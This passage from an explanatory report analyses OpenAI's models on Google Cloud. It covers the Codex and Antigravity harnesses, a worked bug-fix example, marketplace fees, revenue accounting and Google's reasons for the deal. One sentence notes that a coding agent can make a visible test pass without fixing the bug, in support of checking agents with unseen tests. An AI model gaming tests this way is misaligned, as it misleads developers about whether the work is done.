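The companies had not published a list of regions for OpenAI's models either. This makes Google's promise about "designated data boundaries" hard to assess, because customers don't know which boundaries they can designate. A German hospital that must keep patient records in the European Union could not tell from the announcement whether it could use the models. Even with Claude, customers can't keep requests to models newer than Sonnet 4.6 in a single region, because Google offers those models only through a global service or across the whole of the US or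 the European Union.

More than six weeks after the announcement, there was still no sign of general availability. Google Cloud's release notes for 6 to 23 November announce Claude Fable 5.2, three models from Meta and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but no GPT model from OpenAI.

By mid-November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't appear in Google's notes for those weeks, so Google probably hadn't made it generally available by 23 November. Google could still have added it to the private preview without announcing it. The OpenAI preview itself opened on 21 October and doesn't appear in Google's entry for that day.

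## How do Codex and Antigravity fit together?

Codex and Antigravity are competing products that do much the same job, and OpenAI and Google plan to connect OpenAI's models to both. Developers can keep using Codex and have Google Cloud run the model behind it. Once Google adds the option, they will also be able to choose an OpenAI model in Antigravity. As of early December 2026, only the Codex connection existed, and only for customers in the private preview.

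### Models and harnesses

A model can write code, but it can't save the code to a file or run it. For software work, developers put the model inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, files and instructions and runs it as an agent. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent reads the relevant files, makes a change and tests it, then repeats until the job is finished or it needs the user's help.

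The harness starts by sending the model a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs commands. To use a tool, the model writes a short request in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and sends the result back. The model then writes its next request, and a long job can take hundreds of these exchanges.

Codex and Antigravity are harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 are models. OpenAI (2026) also calls Codex a harness. In April, it announced that businesses could run agents built on the "Codex harness" on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

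A harness can run models from companies other than its maker. *Codex CLI Custom Model Providers* (2026), a configuration guide from April, shows how to connect the command-line version of Codex to Google's AI platform and run Gemini 2.5 Pro in it. So developers could send Codex's requests to Google six months before the deal, although they had to set up the connection themselves. In October, Google added OpenAI's frontier models to that platform.

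### Fixing a test with Codex and Google Cloud

Suppose an online shop has a bug in its checkout. A customer with a $10 coupon buys goods worth $100, and sales tax is 8%. The shop should subtract the coupon before adding tax:

($100 − $10) × 1.08 = $97.20

Its code adds the tax first and charges $98.00. One of the shop's automated tests expects $97.20, so it fails.

A developer at the shop, which has access to the preview, opens Codex on a laptop and asks it to fix the failing test. The work might go like this:

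1. Codex puts together a request containing the developer's message, OpenAI's standing instructions for the agent, the list of tools and any rules the shop keeps with its code. It sends the request to Google Cloud.
2. GPT-6 Astra, running in a Google data center, responds with a request to run the test.
3. Codex runs the test on the laptop and sends back the error message, which shows $98.00 where the test expected $97.20.
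4. The model asks to see the file that calculates the total. Codex reads the file and sends its contents to Google.
5. The model writes a correction. Codex changes the file on the laptop and runs the test again.
6. The test passes, and the developer reviews the change before adding it to the shop's code.

OpenAI supplies the interface, the agent's instructions and tools, and the model. Google supplies the computing for the model, and everything else runs on the laptop. The shop's full code stays where it was, but Codex sends the parts it reads to Google, often more than once, because the model needs the earlier exchanges as well as the latest one. Google handles that text under the preview's logging and data rules.

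For developers, little changes except where Codex sends its requests. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a one-line setting in a text file that replaces the usual OpenAI address with another. The Google connection probably uses a similar setting, along with Google Cloud credentials. AWS customers can connect Codex to Amazon's cloud in much the same way.

The other address has to accept requests in the format Codex uses. Google already had experience with this. Three Meta models it added in November use an API compatible with OpenAI's, according to Google Cloud's release notes.

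Some Codex features may not be available through Google Cloud. Codex can run tasks on OpenAI's servers while the developer's computer is off, but the companies have promised only that the command-line and desktop versions can use Google for inference. It's also unclear whether Codex still sends usage data to OpenAI when Google runs the model, which a company that chose Google to avoid adding a supplier would want to check.

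### What Antigravity does

Google introduced Antigravity in November 2025. IndiaNIC, a software company, described it as part of the same set of releases as Google's Gemini 3 model. It began as a code editor with an agent in a side panel and now comes in three forms, according to Copes:

- The Antigravity app is a desktop program for conversations with agents and has no code editor. Google puts most of its effort into this version.
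- The Antigravity IDE (integrated development environment) is the original editor, based on Microsoft's VS Code.
- The Antigravity CLI (command-line interface) runs the same agent in a terminal. Google Cloud offers it to developers who want something more lightweight.

A user describes a task and can ask the agent for a plan before it changes anything. The agent then edits files and runs commands, and can open a web page in a browser to check that the result works. It asks for approval when the user's settings require it. Users can run several agents at once, each on its own project. In November, Google also began previewing a team of agents that divide up one project and check one another's work (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

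Antigravity has offered other companies' models for some time. In August 2026 users could choose among several Gemini models, Claude and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Digital Matters' *Google Antigravity Model Selection* (2026). In October Google added Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026) lists as available to eligible Google Cloud customers and developers.

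So OpenAI's promised arrival in Antigravity would be a return of sorts, this time with its frontier models.

### Fixing the same test in Antigravity

If Google adds GPT-6 Astra to Antigravity, the shop's developer could choose it from a menu and type the same request. As before, the agent would run the test, read the file, correct the order of the calculation and rerun the test. It could also open the shop's checkout page in a browser, enter the coupon and confirm that the total is $97.20.

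In this case, Google would write the agent's standing instructions and decide which tools the model gets. OpenAI would supply only the model.

| | Codex with Google Cloud | Antigravity with an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | OpenAI | Google |
| Agent's instructions and tools | OpenAI | Google |
| Model | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Computing for the model | Google | Probably Google |
| Where files and commands stay | Developer's computer | Developer's computer |
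| Status in early December 2026 | Private preview | Promised, no date |

The table has "probably" for Antigravity's computing because the choice of model can change where the code goes. Copes, who used a personal subscription to Google's AI services, found that Antigravity sends prompts and the relevant code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the user picks a Claude model. Google may handle its business customers' code differently, since it runs a version of Claude for them itself. OpenAI's models already run on Google's infrastructure in the preview, so Antigravity could use them there too. Until Google publishes the details, the shop shouldn't assume that using a Google product keeps its code within Google.

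Switching between the two harnesses is fairly easy. When a Codex user installs Antigravity, Google's app offers to import their setup, including their written instructions, reusable skills and connections to outside tools. The shop could therefore give both agents the same rules for handling money in its code, though OpenAI's and Google's built-in instructions would still differ.

### The Gemini agent

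OpenAI also promised its models for the Gemini agent, which Google announced on 8 October 2026, less than two weeks before the deal. Antigravity is mainly for software developers, while Google sells the Gemini agent to whole companies. Kurian (2026) introduced the Gemini agent in *Gemini at Work 2026* as "a single, universal agent for work" that answers questions, handles office tasks, creates images, and writes and runs code.

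Employees can reach it through the web, a phone, a desktop or the command line, and from inside Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 or Slack. It keeps the same memory in all of them. It can also create smaller agents for particular jobs, each with its own storage and company email address. Dotson (2026), in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*, lists connections to business systems such as Salesforce, databases such as Snowflake and the programming tools Git and Jira.

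At the shop, a customer-service worker could tell the Gemini agent in Slack that coupon users were paying 80 cents too much. With the right permissions, the agent could look up the affected orders, draft an apology and open a report for the developers. It might also correct the code.

The Gemini agent is also a harness that can run more than one company's models. Each job runs on a model suited to it, so a simple question might go to the small, quick Gemini Flash and a long project to a more capable model. Claude was available from the start, and Google said other companies' models would follow. An OpenAI model would be one more option. A developer using Antigravity picks GPT-6 Astra from a menu, but the customer-service worker might never know which company's model handled the request.

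### What had arrived by December

OpenAI's models do not appear to have reached Antigravity or the Gemini agent by early December, about six weeks after OpenAI said they would arrive "soon". Antigravity had fewer OpenAI models than in the summer. 凤凰网's *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 2 December, reported that gpt-oss was no longer on the menu, which listed three Gemini 4 models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Orchestrator, a feature that assigns parts of a job to different models.

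Google also removed two older Gemini models on 30 November, to concentrate computing on newer ones. Dropping gpt-oss may therefore have been routine, and it doesn't show that Google had changed its mind about OpenAI. Google could also be testing GPT-6 models in Antigravity with a few business customers whose model menus the public can't see.

Google was still promoting Antigravity mostly as a place to use Gemini. On 30 November it published an interview with Varun Mohan, who leads the product. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026) presented the interview as an account of how agents and Gemini 4 models are changing software engineering.

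### Does the same model work equally well in both?

GPT-6 Astra is the same model in both Codex and Antigravity, but the harness can affect its results. Without a tool for running tests, for example, the model could only guess whether its correction to the checkout had worked. Codex and Antigravity both have that tool, so the remaining question is how much results differ between two good harnesses.

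They could differ in which files they show the model. Suppose the shop's phone app calculates its total in a separate file with the same mistake. If the harness encourages the model to search the whole project, it may find and fix both mistakes. If the model sees only the file behind the failing test, it may fix only that file. The test would pass either way, but phone customers would still pay too much if the app's file wasn't fixed.

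Google's Orchestrator gives some evidence that the software around the models matters. It can have Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model for difficult reasoning, study the code and write a plan. It then gives the plan to the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which writes the code and runs the tests. In Google's own tests, this method completed tasks 19% faster and used 24% less of the user's allowance, according to 凤凰网.

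Those figures are weak evidence about OpenAI's models. Google ran the tests on its own product, and the tests measure speed and usage, which can improve even if the code gets no better. Orchestrator also changes which models do the work, so the gains don't come from the harness alone. Google's example uses only Gemini models, so a developer who picks GPT-6 Astra might not get the same benefit.

OpenAI likely has an advantage with Codex because it builds both the model and the harness and can adjust each to suit the other, often before the model is public. Google would have to adapt Antigravity to a competitor's models, and it has less reason to prioritize them over its own. But Google has good reason to improve Antigravity, and many improvements, such as better file search or browser testing, should help any model.

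Customers can't compare the two directly until GPT-6 Astra is available in Antigravity. The shop could then take 20 bugs its developers have already fixed, restore the broken code and give each bug to both products. It should check the results with tests the agents haven't seen, since an agent can make a visible test pass without fixing the bug. The cost of each fix and the time developers spend reviewing it would also matter, since redoing a cheaper agent's work could cancel out the savings.

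## Who gets paid when a Google Cloud customer uses an OpenAI model?

The customer pays Google, and Google passes part of the money to OpenAI. OpenAI may then owe Microsoft a share of what it receives. Google and OpenAI haven't published how they divide the payment, but Google's standard fees and Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) allow a rough estimate.

### How the purchase works

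Customers buy OpenAI's models through Google Cloud Marketplace and pay for them on their Google invoice. Generally, 100% of Marketplace spending may count toward a customer's minimum commitment to Google. The exclusions, which Google can change at its sole discretion, include Google Maps, Google Ads, professional services and any Marketplace product that doesn't run on Google Cloud. OpenAI's models should qualify because they run on Google's infrastructure.

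Google's list of exclusions gives no upper limit, but other sources do. ChannelE2E and SiliconANGLE (2025), two trade publications that covered the rule when Google introduced it, put the limit for purchases through a reseller at 25% of the customer's total commitment. Redress Compliance's *google cloud commit swap and substitution rights*, a consultancy's guide, puts the limit at up to 50% for software that customers buy directly. A large customer would need to check its own contract to confirm the 50% figure.

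### When a commitment saves money

A hypothetical firm has committed to spend $50 million with Google Cloud this year. It will use only $44 million of Google Cloud's other services, and it needs $5 million of OpenAI usage, which costs the same from any seller.

If the firm buys the OpenAI usage through Google, its Google spending comes to $49 million, which is still below the minimum, so it pays $50 million. If it buys from OpenAI directly, it owes Google the $50 million minimum and OpenAI another $5 million, for a total of $55 million.

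The advantage disappears if the firm would spend $52 million with Google even without the OpenAI usage. It would already have passed its minimum, so the OpenAI usage would add $5 million to its costs wherever the firm bought it.

| Google spending without OpenAI | Total if bought through Google | Total if bought elsewhere | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | $50 million | $55 million | $5 million |
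| $48 million | $53 million | $55 million | $2 million |
| $52 million | $57 million | $57 million | None |

The firm saves either the full price of the OpenAI usage or the unused part of its commitment, whichever is smaller.

A limit on Marketplace purchases could reduce the saving. The $5 million of OpenAI usage is 10% of the firm's commitment, which is below both reported limits. But suppose the firm buys through a reseller, and other companies' software already accounts for $12 million of its $44 million. The 25% limit is $12.5 million, so only $500,000 of the OpenAI usage would count. The firm would pay $54.5 million and save $500,000.

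An unused commitment gives the firm a reason to buy from Google, but not to choose OpenAI's models over the others in Model Garden. The firm could spend the same money on Gemini or Claude. Gemini might be cheaper, since Redress Compliance says Marketplace purchases don't earn the discount that large customers negotiate on their commitments. The firm could also commit to spending less with Google when it renews its contract.

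### Flexible Savings Plans

Google's Flexible Savings Plans give a separate discount to customers who commit to spending a set amount on its AI services every month. OpenAI usage will qualify, according to Pogorelec. One-year plans give 10% off and three-year plans 20%, the same rates that Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported in August.

Under the rules in Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans*, customers can't cancel, and they lose any part of the monthly amount they don't use. They pay the normal price for anything above it. A one-year plan therefore saves money only if the customer uses more than about 90% of what the plan covers, and a three-year plan only if they use more than about 80%.

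Some products count toward the monthly amount but get no extra discount, including several kinds of model capacity that customers reserve for three months or a year. Pogorelec describes the plans as lowering token costs across model providers, which suggests that ordinary pay-per-token use of OpenAI's models gets the discount.

If so, a savings plan helps the firm that has already passed its $50 million minimum. A 10% discount on all its OpenAI usage would cut that bill from $5 million to $4.5 million and its total from $57 million to $56.5 million. The firm with $44 million of other spending would save nothing more, because it would still owe the $50 million minimum.

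Under a three-year plan, the firm would have to keep buying AI services from Google, but it could spend the money on other companies' models instead of OpenAI's.

### Google's cut

Cloud providers usually keep part of what they collect for other companies, as Hu noted. Google publishes its standard rates for software sellers in Google Cloud's *Vendor Net Revenue Schedule* (2025), which applies to "eligible partners":

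- Google keeps 3% of ordinary sales and of new negotiated contracts worth less than $1 million.
- It keeps 2% of new negotiated contracts worth at least $1 million but less than $10 million.
- It keeps 1.5% of larger contracts and of most renewals.

Google's share stays at 3% for products that charge only for usage, however much the customer buys, because Google Cloud counts the value of such a contract as zero. If OpenAI sold its models this way on standard terms, Google would keep $150,000 of the invented firm's $5 million.

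OpenAI may pay much more than that, since Anthropic does. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on Anthropic's IPO filing, puts the company's 2025 sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies roughly $351 million in distribution fees, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, Google would keep about $800,000 of the $5 million.

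The 16 cents is an average for two cloud providers, so Google's own rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI negotiated separately and may have got better or worse terms. Still, Anthropic's fees show that a leading AI developer can't assume it will get the 3% rate.

Mike Leone, the Moor Insights & Strategy analyst, told Fried that customers will still pay Google for its platform, data services and security, whichever models they choose.

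### Computing, Microsoft and what is left for OpenAI

Running the models probably costs more than distributing them. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That is about 48 cents per dollar of revenue, but it is only a rough guide to what OpenAI spends on a sale through Google, because the two companies' costs may differ and Anthropic's total may include more than inference. The ratio also changes quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing than it took in.

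Google probably runs OpenAI's models, which would mean it also supplies the computing. It could charge OpenAI for the computing, or cover the cost itself and keep more of each sale. Google's cut therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI keeps unless we also know who pays for the computing. For example, if Google kept 3 cents of each dollar and OpenAI paid 48 cents for computing, OpenAI would have 49 cents left. If Google kept 50 cents and covered the computing, OpenAI would have 50 cents left.

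OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20% up to a cap. Sales on rival clouds probably count, because the companies listed no exemption for them when they announced the April 2026 amendment, but the published terms aren't explicit about this.

The table shows how $1 from a customer might be divided if OpenAI's computing costs resembled Anthropic's and OpenAI paid for the computing:

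| Part of the dollar | Amount | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cut | 3 to 16 cents | Google's standard 3% is public, and the 16% is Anthropic's reported average. OpenAI's rate is unknown. |
| Computing | About 48 cents | This is based on Anthropic's total computing costs. OpenAI's cost on Google Cloud is unknown. |
| Microsoft's share | 0 to 20 cents | Reporters put the rate at 20%. Whether it covers these sales is unknown. |
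| Left for OpenAI | 16 to 49 cents | OpenAI has to pay its staff and other costs from this. |

The real amounts could fall outside these ranges. Still, Microsoft's share could matter more to OpenAI than Google's cut, because it makes a difference of up to 20 cents, while the two rates for Google differ by 13 cents.

OpenAI may also have to wait for its money, since Google bills the customer first. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it for Anthropic, according to 龙. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay over the payments Amazon and Google collect could hurt its cash flow.

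### Gross and net revenue

AI companies can report the same sale in different ways. If a customer pays $100 for a model and the cloud provider keeps $16, a developer that reports gross revenue records $100 in revenue and $16 in expenses, while one that reports net revenue records $84 in revenue.

Both developers end up with $84. If each has another $50 in costs, each makes a $34 profit. That profit is 34% of gross revenue but about 40% of net revenue, so a company that reports gross revenue looks larger and less profitable for its size than one that reports net.

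Anthropic reports gross revenue from sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI reports net revenue from some of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that this depends on who controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. She said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

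OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June Reuters report that 龙 cites. Anthropic replied that it follows accounting standards and is the principal in these sales. The fees Anthropic paid in 2025 were about 8% of its revenue that year, well under $1 billion. But by late May 2026 its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $47 billion, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). If fees were still 8% of revenue, they would come to nearly $4 billion a year, so OpenAI's claim was plausible by then.

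Most of Anthropic's lead would remain without the accounting difference, though. In September, Axios compared annualized revenue of more than $65 billion at Anthropic with more than $40 billion at OpenAI. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances said net reporting would lower its figure by 6% to 10%. Anthropic would still be about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

That comparison adjusts only Anthropic's revenue. Patience wrote that OpenAI counted as revenue about 20 cents of every dollar customers spent on its models through a cloud partner, so reporting those sales in full would make that revenue five times as large. The 20 cents seems to be what Microsoft used to pay OpenAI for sales on Azure. Those payments ended in April, so the same sales may now add nothing to OpenAI's revenue. To compare how much customers spend on each company's models, an investor would also need to know Microsoft's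 sales of OpenAI's models.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI will report its sales through Google Cloud as gross or net revenue. If Google sets the price and delivers the service, OpenAI will have a stronger case for reporting net. The choice could change how much Microsoft receives if its share is based on the revenue OpenAI reports. On the $100 sale, a 20% share would be $20 if OpenAI reports gross revenue and $16.80 if it reports net.

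### How much Anthropic sells through other companies' clouds

Sales through cloud providers can become a large part of an AI company's business. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds, Hu reported for Reuters, citing the company's IPO filing. The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to 龙.

The marketplaces' share of revenue has since leveled off, while sales through them have kept growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) put cloud marketplaces at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which may include sales through Microsoft's marketplace. Tully gives revenue of $16.3 billion for those six months, so the marketplaces accounted for about $7.8 billion. That is more than three times what Anthropic sold through Amazon and Google in all of 2025.

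Gross reporting slightly raises the 2025 share, which would have been about 43% without the fees that Amazon and Google kept. The share also doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic gained through the clouds, since some would have bought Claude directly.

OpenAI will probably depend less on cloud providers than Anthropic does. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions directly to a huge number of consumers, while businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Patience.

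OpenAI could lose money on the Google deal if too many existing customers switch to buying through Google. If OpenAI's costs matched Anthropic's, each dollar of sales that moved from its own API to Google would cost it 16 cents in fees, while each dollar of new sales would bring in 36 cents after fees and computing. To break even, OpenAI would need about 44 cents of new sales for every dollar that moved, or a full dollar if Microsoft also took 20 cents of every dollar.

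## Why does Google sell a rival's models next to Gemini?

Google probably expects to earn more by keeping businesses on its cloud than by steering them all to Gemini. Comments from its executives suggest this reasoning, though Google hasn't published a full business case. Many businesses want models from several companies, and some may move work to another cloud if Google Cloud doesn't sell OpenAI's. Customers who stay will keep paying Google for storage, security and computing, whichever model they choose.

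The deal also has costs. Google could lose Gemini sales, keep less of each sale and use scarce computing to serve a competitor's customers.

### Why businesses want several models

Google was selling Claude alongside Gemini long before the OpenAI deal. When it added Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Michael Gerstenhaber, a Google Cloud vice president, called model choice "a core tenet of our platform" (Gerstenhaber, 2025, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.5 on Vertex AI*). Kurian has similarly called Google Cloud an open platform. When the OpenAI preview opened, Gerstenhaber said customers could switch between models based on performance, response time and cost, as Pogorelec reported.

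Test results give businesses a reason to switch. On 28 October, a week after the OpenAI announcement, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model. Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, with 59 points, according to 王 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*. But it didn't win every test:

- On FrontierSWE 2, a test of software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%.
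- On part of OSWorld-2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.2% and Carbon 81.5%.
- On AutomationBench, a test of office work, Carbon scored 53.9%, well ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

A company that writes software and also automates office work could therefore have good reasons to use two or three developers' models.

Most business spending on AI already goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card company (凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), citing CNBC). The data may understate Gemini's share, since companies often pay for Gemini through a cloud invoice instead of with a card. Still, it suggests that many of the OpenAI sales Google hopes to make would not otherwise have gone to Gemini.

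Google also advertises its range of models, calling Google Cloud the only hyperscaler with Gemini, Claude and GPT. AWS and Azure both sell OpenAI's models, so Google's advantage over them is mainly its own model, Gemini. But Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner* describes Oracle as "the first hyperscaler aside from Google Cloud Platform" to offer Gemini as a managed service, and Oracle customers can also spend their credits on OpenAI's models. Google's claim could still be true if Oracle doesn't sell Claude, or if Oracle is too small to count as a hyperscaler.

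### Would customers leave without OpenAI's models?

Some customers would probably choose another cloud to get OpenAI's models, just as some chose Azure over Amazon when only Microsoft's cloud offered the latest ones. Once AWS began selling them too, Google was the only one of the three largest cloud providers without them. Fried wrote that the deal could let Google capture business that might otherwise go to other clouds.

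But Google Cloud was growing very quickly without those models. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue and operating income (the profit left after running costs). The margin and the Gemini figures come from 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on a call with investors held by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

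| Google Cloud | Third quarter of 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.7 billion | About $15.1 billion |
| Operating income | $11.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Operating margin | 36.2% | 23.7% |
| Gemini API use | Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | Less than a quarter of that |

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103%. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the same quarter, to about $33.2 billion, according to 王. Azure was therefore still slightly larger but growing less than half as fast.

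The quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks before Google and OpenAI announced their deal. These results therefore show how strong Google Cloud was beforehand, but not how the deal affected it.

They are also weak evidence that customers didn't mind the lack of OpenAI's models, because Google Cloud might have grown even faster with those models. Some of the growth also came from selling TPU systems, which are built around Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units). Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). A company that buys a TPU system for its own data center isn't choosing between Gemini and GPT on Google's platform. Alphabet told investors that cloud growth was extremely strong even without the TPU systems, but 网易 gives no figure for that growth.

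Customers could also use OpenAI's models without leaving Google Cloud. An online shop, for example, can keep its databases there and send requests straight to OpenAI's API. Google would lose the sale of the model but keep the customer. The customers most likely to leave are those whose rules or contracts stop them from sending data to another supplier, such as some banks and hospitals. Neither company has said how many such customers there are.

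### What Google earns if a customer chooses GPT

Offering AI models helps a cloud provider sell its other services. An agent that answers questions about orders has to read a database, store its work and pass through the customer's security controls, and the provider charges for each of these services. Alphabet's managers told investors that businesses using Gemini were also buying more computing, storage, databases and cybersecurity, according to 网易. OpenAI's models should have a similar effect, since an agent needs the order database whichever model it uses. Google has many other services to sell these customers, and Kurian said 18 of its cloud product lines each bring in more than $1 billion a year.

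Selling GPT may itself be less profitable for Google than selling Gemini, because Google keeps all the revenue from Gemini but passes most of the revenue from GPT to OpenAI. Google's cut is unknown but may lie between its standard 3% and the 16% that Anthropic paid on average.

Even so, a switch from Gemini to GPT wouldn't always cost Google money, because GPT-6 Astra is much more expensive. Google introduced Carbon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Vercel's prices for Astra start at five times as much. For the insurer that wants summaries of 10,000 damage reports, Carbon would cost $500 and Astra $2,500. The table assumes that Google makes its average cloud margin of 36.2% on Gemini and sells Astra at Vercel's prices:

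| The insurer's choice | Insurer pays | Google earns |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon for 10,000 reports | $500 | About $181 |
| Astra for 10,000 reports | $2,500 | $75 to $400 |
| Astra for 2,000 reports | $500 | $15 to $80 |

If the insurer will pay five times as much for Astra, Google could earn more than it would from Gemini. If the insurer has only $500 to spend, Google earns less than half as much from Astra as from Gemini, even with the higher cut. The actual margin on Gemini could be far from the average, especially at an introductory price. The table also leaves out any profit or loss Google makes on the computing for OpenAI's models.

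Google could also lose money when customers pay for OpenAI's models out of an existing spending commitment. The firm that must spend $50 million with Google this year needs only $44 million of Google's other services, so without OpenAI's models it might pay for $6 million of services it never uses. If it spends $5 million of that on OpenAI's models, Google still collects $50 million but has to pass some of it to OpenAI. If Google kept 16% of the $5 million, it would pass on $4.2 million.

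Google would accept that loss if it helped keep the firm as a customer. At the average margin, $44 million of other services earns Google about $16 million a year, or $48 million over a three-year renewal. The arrangement would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the firm by about 9 percentage points:

$4.2 million ÷ $48 million ≈ 9%

This is a rough guide, because a firm that leaves rarely moves everything at once. But it shows why Google might sell OpenAI's models even if it makes little on them directly, since the deal is worthwhile if it keeps just a small share of large customers from leaving.

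Claude is the closest thing to a test of whether selling another company's models hurts Gemini. Google sold Claude throughout the year to September 2026, and Gemini API use more than quadrupled in that time. The competition clearly didn't stop Gemini's growth, though it may have slowed it. The comparison with OpenAI is inexact because Google is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits from Claude's success as a shareholder as well as a seller. Google has announced no similar stake in OpenAI.

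### Giving scarce computing to a competitor

Google doesn't have enough computing capacity for its own models. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the shortage was holding back Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google released before Carbon. Argon's use still grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week on Google's developer platform as Gemini 3's had. Google also planned to rent more computing capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter. Alphabet expected this to reduce its cloud margin in the near term.

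Google cannot use the processors it sets aside for GPT-6 Astra to run Gemini. If the processor shortage is severe enough, selling OpenAI's models could mean turning away Gemini customers, who might be more profitable. This is a more serious problem for Google than a low marketplace fee, which still adds to its income.

Google's cloud backlog, the revenue customers have contracted to pay but Google hasn't yet earned, stood at $561 billion. Google expected to earn slightly more than 55% of that within 24 months. That is at least $309 billion, or about $39 billion a quarter, compared with the $30.7 billion it earned in the third quarter. Google therefore didn't need OpenAI's models to find customers for the next two years, but it does have to build enough capacity to serve the ones it has.

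Some of that backlog depends on companies with close ties to Google. Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

Google could point out that it already rents computing to OpenAI under a 2025 deal, so refusing to sell OpenAI's models wouldn't have kept its machines for Gemini alone. It can also control how much capacity the models use. It does this now by deciding which customers get into the private preview, whether or not that was the preview's purpose.

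The shortage may also ease. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centers, servers and other long-term assets in the third quarter, more than double what it spent a year earlier, and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Rijo found that it has also promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things in the coming years. Google will need customers to fill those data centers, and a business running GPT there would help pay for them.

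*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was negative $9.1 billion for the quarter. It quoted Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst, who thought Alphabet's problem was paying for its AI expansion, not a lack of demand. If Lango is right, Google has little reason to give OpenAI's models much capacity unless they earn enough to justify it.

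### A sign of confidence or of need?

The analyst Mike Leone thinks the deal shows that Google is confident in Gemini. He told Fried that Gemini "now has to win those customers with OpenAI sitting right next to it". He doesn't expect the deal to hurt Gemini much, because customers will still pay for Google's other services. He thinks that once every cloud has the best models, the provider that best handles a company's data, governance and costs will have the advantage.

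The release of Carbon supports his reading. When Google announced the OpenAI deal, it must have known it was about to release a model that could compete with GPT-6 Astra at a much lower price, so it had less to fear from a direct comparison than with a weaker model. Most customers couldn't make that comparison at first, because Google gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders before opening it more widely, and OpenAI's models were still in private preview.

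If most business spending on AI already goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Ramp data suggests, Google can't expect Gemini alone to satisfy its cloud customers. Its two largest cloud competitors were also selling OpenAI's models by then, so refusing to offer them would have given customers a reason to go elsewhere. Hu describes the deal as part of Google's strategy of offering many companies' models rather than only its own. That strategy would make sense even if Google doubted Gemini.

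Both explanations could be right. Google may believe Gemini will win many customers and still want to earn something from those it loses. The best model also changes often. Within three weeks of Carbon's release, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had a newer Astra. Google started selling the new Claude the day it came out, so customers who preferred it to Carbon could switch without leaving Google Cloud.

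## Where else does OpenAI sell and run its models?

Businesses can buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure, AWS and Oracle, as well as Google Cloud. OpenAI also rents computers from all four companies, and from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider that specializes in AI. The contracts for selling models and renting computers are separate, even when they are with the same company.

### How one cloud can be both seller and supplier

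AWS sells OpenAI's models under a distribution deal and rents machines to OpenAI under a compute deal. When someone asks ChatGPT to plan a week of meals, the answer may come from one of those rented machines. That person deals only with OpenAI, which pays Amazon for the machine. When a bank's software sends a contract to GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock, the bank is AWS's customer and pays Amazon.

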